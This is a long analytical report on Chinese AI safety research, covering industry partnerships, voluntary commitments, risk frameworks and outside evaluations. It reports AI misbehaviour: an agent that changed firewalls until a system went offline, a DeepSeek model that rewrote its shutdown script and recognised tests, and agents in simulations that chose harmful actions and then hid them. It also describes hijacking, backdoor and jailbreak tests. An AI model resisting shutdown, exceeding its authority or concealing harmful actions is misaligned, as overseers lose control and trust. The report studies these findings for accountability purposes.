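The researchers demonstrated a failure at every stage. In one, which involved no attacker, a user asked for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. Each step had seemed reasonable on its own. Deng and colleagues argue that defences at a single stage cannot deal with problems that build up over several. For example, filtering web pages gives little protection if a malicious plug-in is already running.

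Their argument is convincing, but they did not build the full set of defences or measure how well it works. Their own table of 15 threats doesn't support their claim that the layers provide redundant protection, so that no single failure would let an attacker in. Ten of the threats, including hidden instructions and false memories, have only one layer of defence. The framework also assumes that the underlying model is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover the kind of backdoor that the Tencent-funded researchers studied.

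By June 2026 this was one of several layered designs. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists others with three or four layers, as well as a security comparison of six products in the OpenClaw family.

Ten of the 18 authors were at Tsinghua, seven were at Ant Group, and one, Xinhao Deng, listed both. Double affiliations are common among students on company internships and researchers with two posts, and the paper doesn't say which applies to Deng. In an internship, the company gets a trained researcher for several months and the student works on a problem from industry. The last three authors were all at Tsinghua, so a count by anchor author would give Ant no credit for the paper.

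Deng and four of the other authors had published a paper on hijacking agents in February, so the university researchers were working on the subject before the joint paper came out, as with the backdoor study. Ant, which runs a payment app, has an obvious use for research on agents that exceed their instructions.

### Companies founded from university groups

Zhipu and RealAI both have roots at Tsinghua. Researchers in a spin-off company no longer have to ask another organisation for money or models, but they do have to sell something, and this affects what they study.

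Zhipu sells models, and Tsinghua researchers still contribute to them. The GLM-5 report, for example, lists Huang Minlie as an author. RealAI sells safety services, which according to ChinaTalk include attack tests, content filtering, monitoring after release and help with government registration. Its services also cover interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and it publishes research. SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI. RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had, and it has other businesses unrelated to AI safety.

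RealAI's joint study of manipulated images with Tsinghua's Statistical AI and Learning Group is close to the company's commercial work, because a method for finding weaknesses in AI models can become a test that customers pay for. That doesn't make the findings less useful, but RealAI benefits commercially when people worry about flaws in AI models, while Zhipu has the opposite interest.

A university spin-off may go to another company, rather than its old university, for testing. Zhipu, for example, has said that it uses NetEase, a games company, to assess its models for dangerous capabilities before release. NetEase is independent of Zhipu, but Zhipu pays it for this service, which gives NetEase a reason to keep Zhipu happy.

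### Joint laboratories

Joint laboratories are common in Chinese technology research, but few have both a company partner and a clear safety remit. Zhejiang University's *Alibaba joins ZJU in establishing cyberspace security laboratory* (2018) announced an early one, which opened on 24 May that year. It grew out of a laboratory that Alibaba and the university had set up a year earlier for the security of internet-connected devices. The new laboratory worked on network security and opened well before chatbots became a concern.

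ByteDance and Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) founded SIA Lab in October 2024. According to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR established the Joint Research Center for Scalable Large Model Intelligence Technology* (2024), the lab's purpose is to develop more general and scalable systems based on language models. That description does not include safety. Some of the lab's researchers may still study safety, but the lab's existence is not evidence that ByteDance pays Tsinghua for safety research.

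A Greater Bay Area laboratory for generative AI safety and development opened in Shenzhen on 16 September 2025. The Greater Bay Area covers Hong Kong, Macao and part of Guangdong. Hetao Zone's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025) reports that Tencent, the phone maker OPPO, the car maker XPENG and the security company Sangfor sent representatives to the opening. Attending the opening is a much smaller commitment than supplying staff or money, and the launch announcement is not evidence of research.

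The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment has the most explicit interest in advanced AI of any Beijing laboratory, but no company is among its named founders. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

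A single project can produce more than a named laboratory. Huawei and Zhejiang University's school of cyberspace security made DeepSeek-R1-Safe, the retrained version of R1 that did well on open requests for forbidden content and much worse on disguised ones. The project page, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes four steps:

1. The researchers wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples included the reasoning behind each safe answer.
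2. They trained R1 on this material with safety constraints.
3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust its behaviour further.
4. They tested both its safety and its general ability.

Huawei's 1,000 chips provided far more computing power than the academics in the Tencent-funded project had. The work also gave Huawei a chance to show that its chips could handle a very large model. The partners published the new weights, but running them according to the project page's instructions requires at least eight of Huawei's AI servers.

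Baptista of Reuters reported that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. It had already published R1's weights, so Huawei and Zhejiang University could retrain the model without its help. By Huawei's own figures, the new model had an overall safety score of 83%, 8% to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model, and lost less than 1% of R1's performance. The project is mainly content safety research because it emphasizes laws and core values, though the technique could also teach a model to refuse help with weapons.

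### Research funds

A company can also pay for research without having staff on the paper. *M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, describes a set of safety tests for Chinese language models. Three of the work's four funders were public programmes, and the fourth was a joint research fund of Ant Group and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society.

The tests cover general use and education, and divide the risks into content safety and "functional safety". The authors came mainly from Beijing Jiaotong University, the China University of Labor Relations and the Institute of Automation. One also listed a small Beijing AI company, but none listed Ant, so its contribution would not appear in a count of authors by affiliation. It is unclear from the funding note whether Ant, the society or the researchers chose the subject.

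This kind of funding gives academics more freedom than a contract to test one product, but it may still steer their research if the fund invites proposals only on topics that interest the company. A list of successful and rejected proposals would show whether it does, which the funded papers alone cannot.

### Shared testing

Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1 with CAICT, a state institute. According to ChinAI, 6% of reasoning processes in the full version of R1, which has 671 billion parameters, touched on sensitive categories.

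The finding matters because a filter that checks only the final answer will miss anything objectionable in the reasoning. But the 6% figure is hard to interpret because ChinAI's summary leaves out how many requests there were, how provocative they were and which categories counted as sensitive. The 6% could include cases where a model mentions a forbidden subject while deciding to refuse a request, as well as cases where it works out how to fulfil the request.

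Ant makes its own language models, so it was helping to test a competitor. CAICT's involvement provides some protection against bias. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so other researchers could repeat the test if they had the questions.

University researchers can also test open-weight models without a company partner. According to the same CAICT report, a Peking University group found that an ordinary-looking question or random characters could send R1 into a chain of reasoning that it could not stop. An attacker could use such a flaw to waste a service's computing power. Open weights reduce a company's influence over research on its models, because academics no longer need permission to look for problems.

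Some joint testing leads directly to repairs. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability in OpenClaw and published a patch for it, according to AI Safety in China. Other collaborations produce principles that may influence later standards, rather than tests or research results. In July 2025, CAICT, Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and the United Nations' industrial development agency launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's aims as safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international cooperation.

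### Membership networks

In China, the institutions that discuss AI safety abroad and the companies that take part in tests at home belong to separate networks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members of CnAISDA, the association that represents China in international safety discussions. They are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and one other government-affiliated think tank. None is a company, although companies restated their safety commitments under the association's name in July 2025.

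The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority at home was innovation. The association can introduce researchers to one another and to foreign institutes. It has no known budget of its own, so it is poorly placed to pay for a large experiment or give a university access to a company's unreleased model.

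Companies instead belong to CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. After OpenClaw became popular, the alliance collected good practices from the cloud companies that host it and tested their security. Its members supply models and experience, but CAICT decides which tests to offer and so chooses most of the questions. CAICT belongs to both networks and is the clearest link between them.

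### Shanghai AI Laboratory as developer and tester

Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't fit easily into any of these arrangements. It develops the InternLM language models and the InternVL models, which also handle images. It receives state support, does commercial work and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares its own and other developers' models on hundreds of tests.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that building models makes the laboratory a better tester. Besides sending questions to a chatbot and counting the answers, a tester needs to know how text-generation settings change the results, how safety training affects a model's other abilities and whether the test questions have leaked into the training data. Researchers who have trained a large model have dealt with these problems themselves. They also know how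 to examine unfinished versions of a model and the calculations inside it.

This expertise is most useful when the tester can see inside the model, but the developer of a closed model decides what the laboratory can see. Although the laboratory may have the skills of a national testing institute, Triolo found little public evidence that it could require Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu to hand over a model before release, or that its findings automatically affected government approval.

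The laboratory has a conflict of interest because a good result for a competitor's model can make InternLM look worse, and private access to the competitor's model could help the laboratory improve its own. Triolo lists the laboratory's several roles as a limitation but does not accuse it of favouring its own models.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) introduced SafeWork-R1, a model it had trained to become safer and more capable at the same time. Its main results chart included FLAMES, a test the laboratory had published itself. FLAMES covers ordinary harms as well as Chinese values such as harmony, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Developers know what scores well on a test their colleagues wrote, even if they never train on its questions. An improvement on FLAMES is therefore weaker evidence than the same improvement on a secret test written elsewhere.

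The conflict of interest is more serious when outsiders cannot repeat a test. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a public test on an open-weight model and expose a biased result, but no outsider can rerun a private test of an unreleased model. Inside knowledge is most valuable and independence matters most in these private tests. Separate staff for testing and development would help, as would a second tester with no models to sell. CAICT partly fits that description, though it has its own ties to the industry.

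The laboratory also gets less outside scrutiny than it seems to. Concordia AI, which reports on the laboratory, was its partner on a framework for managing severe risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* In March 2026, at the first meeting of the TC260 working group he chairs, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. If they did, foreign regulators would have good reason to ask who checks the laboratory's tests of its own models.

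### Do partnerships turn research towards product security?

The projects with a company partner or funder have mostly dealt with the security and content of existing products.

| Project | Company | Main partner or researchers | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in agents | Tencent | Renmin and Peking universities | System security |
| Manipulated images | RealAI | Tsinghua University | System security |
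| OpenClaw framework | Ant Group | Tsinghua University | System security |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Huawei | Zhejiang University | Content safety |
| M3-SafetyBench | Ant Group, through a fund | Beijing Jiaotong University and others | Content and functional safety |
| Test of R1's reasoning | Ant Group | CAICT | Content safety |
| Oversight of superhuman AI | Xiaohongshu | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Frontier AI safety |

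The sample is not random, and one more project could change the balance noticeably. But it is consistent with what Alvin Graylin heard at the 2026 World AI Conference. He reports that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese AI developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

The exception in the table comes from Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote. Its research with the Chinese Academy of Sciences has no obvious use in running a social media app. They studied how people could supervise an AI system whose work is too difficult for them to judge directly. People instead judge a critique of the work, or a critique of that critique. The experiments suggested that this was often easier and more accurate than judging the original work, but current AI models were poor at criticising their own output in this way.

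Companies can also study such questions without a university. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy found that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker one learn to supervise. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, who named no company among their partners, studied catastrophic decisions by AI agents. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models and found that many chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up. Concordia AI selected all three papers as noteworthy in early 2025, so they may not be typical.

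The backdoor and OpenClaw papers are closely related to their academic authors' earlier work, so there is little sign that company money pulled these researchers away from frontier risks. The companies more likely chose partners whose interests matched their own. Company funding could still narrow the field over time, because a professor with a grant can take on more students, who tend to continue her line of research.

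Product security also overlaps with frontier safety. A backdoor that leaves the final answer correct poses much the same problem as a model that hides its aims, because a tester who checks only the answer will miss both. The OpenClaw agent that shut down a system after a request for a security check exceeded its authority with no attacker involved. The same failure in a more capable agent with wider access would be a loss of control.

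## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

Most of China's leading AI developers have publicly promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release and share their safety research. By December 2026 several had taken some steps on each promise, but few had published enough for outsiders to judge how well they had done. In 2024 Zhipu also signed a promise to set limits on dangerous abilities and plan what it would do if a model reached them. DeepSeek did not sign it that year, but appears to have been the first Chinese model company to publish a policy of this kind.

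### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, although the organisers had approached others. In 2025, AI Frontiers referred to more than one Chinese signatory, so at least one other Chinese company evidently signed later.

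The Seoul text is mainly about red lines, which are levels of severe risk that a model should not reach. Each company was to choose its own red lines and work out what to do if a model crossed one. The signatories also promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and make someone at each company responsible for safety.

CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a Chinese counterpart in December 2024, and 17 companies signed it. All six large technology groups were represented (ByteDance by its cloud business, Volcano Engine). Among the model start-ups, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax signed, but Moonshot AI was not on the first list of signatories. Other signatories included SenseTime, the security company 360 and the network operator China Mobile.

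The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. Companies are to name a person responsible for safety and "establish specialized teams to conduct AI risk assessments". They are also to have red-teaming experts "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", study risks in new uses of AI, such as agents and robots, and "share research findings with the public transparently". The other three promises cover data, the security of computer systems, and transparency, including telling the public about a model's limitations and risks.

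Singer found the Chinese commitments so similar to the Seoul ones, sometimes word for word, that he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired them. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open-source projects, but it has no red lines. The nearest equivalent is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which companies don't have to publish, and they don't have to hold back a model that exceeds them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

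In July 2025 companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence is hard to interpret, because the company had signed much the same text seven months earlier and nothing suggests that it withdrew.

### What would count as keeping them

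All these promises are voluntary, and they are loose enough that a company could claim to have kept them after doing very little. The table separates evidence a company could produce easily from evidence that would be hard to produce without real work.

| Promise | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | A department's name, a job advertisement | A named head, staff numbers, power to delay a release |
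| Testing before release | A statement that tests took place | Methods and results for that model by launch day |
| Safety research | A white paper that lists risks | A method or finding that other researchers can check |
| Red lines (Seoul only) | A general list of dangers | Limits, tests for reaching them, and a rule for what happens next |

No outside body is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises. The signatories of the Chinese text accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text doesn't specify who those stakeholders are or what they may inspect. CnAISDA could be a natural choice, but the Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models. CAICT tests models, but it also manages the alliance whose members made the promises.

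### Teams, testing and research

Large companies could most easily keep the promise to set up a safety team, because they already employed security staff. Alibaba has both safety staff within its Qwen team and a company security team. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers in several countries, counts this two-layer arrangement in Alibaba's favour. ByteDance named a head of its new safety department in October 2026. Outsiders do not have staff numbers or any record of a safety team stopping a release.

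The promise to test is harder to assess. According to China Economic Review, SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results covered nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Seven of them are on the alliance's list. Few of their models had a published result, but that doesn't show how many promises they broke. The count starts in 2021, more than three years before the commitments existed, and the commitments require companies to run tests but don't explicitly require them to publish the results.

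Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a year and a half after signing the alliance's safety commitments. It was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. US government testers looked for Zhipu's own results on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests, and found none. Zhipu may have run such tests privately and so kept its promise on testing. But it probably did not keep its promise on transparency, which covers a model's potential risks as well as its abilities.

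Several companies have kept the promise on research. ByteDance's work on stopping harmful answers and Alibaba's guardrail models offer new methods that anyone can examine, and Ant Group and Tencent staff have co-written papers on attacks against agents. But the promise is easy to keep, because it covers bias and discrimination as well as "uncontrollable elements", and a company could satisfy it without studying loss of control.

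### Which companies have a safety framework?

The main test of the Seoul promise is whether a company has published a safety framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under a typical framework, the developer tests for the model's full abilities during training, before release and after release. It sets conditions for halting release or development if its safeguards are too weak for the risks. It also looks for ways to have a board or an outside party check that it follows its rules.

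By November 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That year AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it said companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence for its latest index until 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies it grades.

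Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 that August was a step towards keeping the Seoul promise, but it was a decision about one model rather than a framework. Nobody outside Zhipu knows what result would have led the company to delay releasing the weights for longer or to keep them private.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will place an unreleased model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. The table combines the accounts in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

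| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, approval by an ethics committee |
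| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Proof of a sufficient margin below the red lines, a written internal record, approval by the ethics committee |

The new committee has at least seven members from departments including security, law, products and management, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also says that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. Publishing a model's weights requires a separate decision from approving it for the company's own online service, because DeepSeek had found that R1 was much safer behind a filter than alone. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will now retest the model in all four areas with the external filters removed.

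The policy has most of the parts that METR describes, but its tiers depend on how a model compares with the open-weight models already available. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is slightly better at hacking than any of them. It belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot AI then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and no longer needs that approval, even though it hasn't changed. This is defensible, because a criminal who can download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

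Fixed red lines could prevent that, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and gives no numerical limits. It doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models either. Future model cards are to state the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for release, so the card for the next major model will be the first real indication of how it applies the policy. The conditions in the two press accounts also concern release. METR describes policies that can halt development as well, which matters if a model could cause harm while a company is still using it internally.

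DeepSeek's policy is still much more than any Chinese company is known to have published before, even though DeepSeek had not signed the July 2025 commitments. Whether a company signs is therefore a poor guide to what it does later.

### The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

DeepSeek's red lines refer to categories in the second version of a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, according to ChinaTechNews. The two organisations published the first version in July 2025, with a process that other developers could adopt for finding, measuring and managing severe risks.

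The framework sets red lines, which mark risks that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who uses the model. In the red zone, it should suspend release, development or both. Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, these zones depend on the danger itself, so another company's release can't move a model between them.

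The two organisations then tested Chinese and foreign models against these limits in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, a program from the British government's AI institute. All the models were in the green or yellow zones, so none crossed a red line. AI Frontiers called the tests a significant advance for China, where earlier work had paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, appeared in February 2026 with new tests for agents.

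DeepSeek's reference to the red lines is the clearest sign so far that a company uses the framework. DeepSeek probably uses only part of it, since it based its tiers on comparisons with competitors instead of adopting the three zones. Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses the framework in its own analysis, but it is state-backed and signed none of these commitments as a company.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

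The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. They used model cards, research papers, test results and policies, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in every area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table includes Anthropic, which got the highest grade, and xAI, an American company that failed.

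| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D− | D− | F | C+ | F |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− | F |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ | D |

In the previous index, from the winter of 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D overall and Alibaba got a D−. The lower grades don't necessarily mean that the companies became less careful, because the experts grade against what they think a company with such powerful models should do, and the models had become much more powerful since then. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

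Zhipu and Alibaba received a D− for safety frameworks despite having none. The institute explains that Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the country's regulations rather than "independent safety leadership". One reviewer called leaving the most extreme risks to the government "complete passivity". That criticism is harsh but has some merit, because a company could follow the rules and still leave much safety work undone. In a conversation summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government.

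The method is biased towards companies that publish a lot and deal with foreign organisations. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond loses credit both for not answering and for the evidence its answers would have provided. Companies also get credit under other indicators for taking part in a European code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, or for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A Chinese company might have good commercial or political reasons to stay out of all three.

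These indicators can't explain the F that all three Chinese companies received for risk assessment, though. That grade depends on whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, tries hard to bring them out and lets outsiders examine its work. DeepSeek's grade might be higher now, because the evidence ends six months before its policy and also predates an outside assessment it commissioned.

### What the Chinese evaluators found

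CAICT's July 2025 test of models that write computer code covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were thus at medium or high risk. CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, but because only four models did better than medium, at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been at medium or high risk. This doesn't mean Alibaba is worse than the others, since it may have had more small or old models in the test.

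CAICT's report also mentions an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose rate of harmful output tripled (a 200% rise) when testers tried to provoke it. The result is almost impossible to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 3% is very different from a rise from 30% to 90%.

Concordia AI names the models it tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform tracks 15 developers from several countries, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia AI uses the same tests for every developer, which is an advantage over companies' own reports.

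In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. One possible reason is that developers have a well-tested way to reduce misuse, by collecting dangerous requests and training the model to refuse them. They have no such simple method for stopping a model from resisting its operators, because the danger lies in what the model does during an ordinary task.

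The platform's second version followed on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is worrying, but changes to the platform could account for some of the increase. The announcement also covers developers worldwide, so it can't be used as a finding about Chinese companies alone.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) gives more detailed evidence on one company, DeepSeek, which commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI states that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. Concordia AI tested the DeepSeek model through its programming interface, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with DeepSeek's previous version and with GLM-5.3,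 Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas of the test. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human experts on some biology tests and could help with laboratory problems. It was substantially safer than the previous version.

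When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points. They also reduced how often the model rewrote the script that would have shut it down, from 40% of the relevant cases to 12%.

The shutdown result may not reflect how the model would behave in real use, because Concordia AI found in the model's logs that it often recognised the test as a test. Still, 12% is high for a model behind guardrails. The result also points to a possible gap in the policy that DeepSeek published a week later. That policy assigns tiers by capability, and Concordia AI's results would probably place this model in L1, the tier with the lightest conditions. But even a weak model can tend to resist shutdown. DeepSeek's usual safety assessment might catch such behaviour,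 but the tier would not reflect it.

Concordia AI now has several connections with DeepSeek. It tested the company's model for a fee, co-wrote the framework from which the company took its red-line categories, and reports on the company in its newsletter. The terms of the assessment reduce the risk of bias, and the unflattering shutdown figure suggests they worked. But an evaluator that hopes for more commissions has a reason to be lenient, and a second evaluator without such connections would make the findings more convincing.

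### What American testers found in GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, may have the opposite bias, because it belongs to the government of China's main rival in AI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) nevertheless includes favorable findings about Zhipu as well as unfavorable ones.

GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's hijacking tests. CAISI had the model work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the test, though not as long as the closed American ones.

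To test GLM-5.2 for misuse, CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten of ExploitBench's attack-writing tasks, it never refused, over as many as 300 steps. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than the American models.

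CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not test any filters on Zhipu's service, whereas it tested the American models with their makers' filters switched on. The results fairly show what a member of the public can do with each model, but they compare the companies' safety efforts less fairly. CAISI treats its figures for GLM-5.2 as a minimum, since anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals.

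CAISI's test questions on cyber and biological misuse are private, so Zhipu can't check the results. When both used the same public test, their results roughly agreed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points below the figure Zhipu later published. CAISI had rebuilt the software that runs the test, which could explain the difference.

### What model tests show about research effort

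All these evaluators tested models, and a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of the research behind it. A company can get good results by copying published methods, or because its model is too weak to be dangerous. Another could employ excellent researchers whose work has not yet reached its products.

Outsiders can learn more by comparing two versions of the same model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro became substantially safer between its April and August versions, which is hard to explain unless someone at the company worked on its safety. But outsiders can't tell from the improvement whether DeepSeek found a new method or applied a known one more thoroughly, or how many people it took.

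GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests in words but then helped to build attacks when the task looked technical. This suggests that Zhipu trained it mainly to recognise bad intentions in a user's message. These failures don't prove neglect, though. Security staff build such attacks to test their own systems, and Zhipu wants them as customers, so it may have decided to allow the work. Zhipu could settle the question by publishing a framework that defines which kinds of help it considers acceptable.

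### The companies' reply to Western criticism

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders told the *South China Morning Post* that their companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged from a Western perspective. The Star's version of the article, *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, adds that developers stressed the cultural context of safety.

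Some objections to the criticism are valid. A foreign index that gives credit for a European code and for answering its own survey partly measures how much a company engages with foreigners. A Chinese company may also give its regulator information that an American company would publish. Foreign graders have partly recognised this. Reviewers for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

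The latest grades don't follow nationality very closely either. For current harms, Zhipu and Alibaba earned a C−, only slightly below the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. Mistral, a French company, received the lowest overall grade. The index also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their earlier pledges to pause development, and finds that Western frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits, a shortcoming they share with DeepSeek's policy.

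The reply is much weaker against the findings on severe risks, because many of those findings come from Chinese organisations. A Chinese state institute rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models as medium or high risk. A Beijing organisation found that DeepSeek's model often rewrote its own shutdown script, and Shanghai AI Laboratory studies deception and self-replication with a British testing program. The companies themselves signed commitments in Chinese that closely follow the Seoul text. China and the West differ on what political speech is acceptable, but a security flaw introduced by a coding model does the same damage in either place.

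Foreign critics and Chinese evaluators disagree more about disclosure than about the risks. CAICT could narrow that disagreement by publishing its results with the models' names. A company that did well would then have evidence that no one could dismiss as a Western judgement, and the companies behind the two high-risk models would have to explain their results to customers.

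## Why do Chinese companies pay for safety research?

Chinese technology companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on safety research, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they study and when. A company might pay for this research because it wants to satisfy the government or sell more products, or because its managers worry about what advanced AI could do. A company can have all three motives, but each would affect its research topics, timing and spending differently.

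### Regulation

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. They require a company to register with the CAC before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or help people organise. They mainly target illegal, harmful or politically sensitive output. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, says in Graylin and colleagues' report on the July 2026 World AI Conference that the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to keep prohibitions narrow and not to deter good-faith innovation.

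Under TC260's February 2024 guidance, a company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of its training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. In a sample of 4,000, up to 160 can fail. This check works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one document in 10,000 explained how to make a nerve agent, the chance that a sample of 4,000 would include at least one such document is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. If a checker did find one, it would count as only one of the 160 failures allowed.

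A national standard followed on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and requires each company to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month, according to the China Media Project. A company that serves the Chinese public therefore needs people year-round to write questions, judge answers and repair filters.

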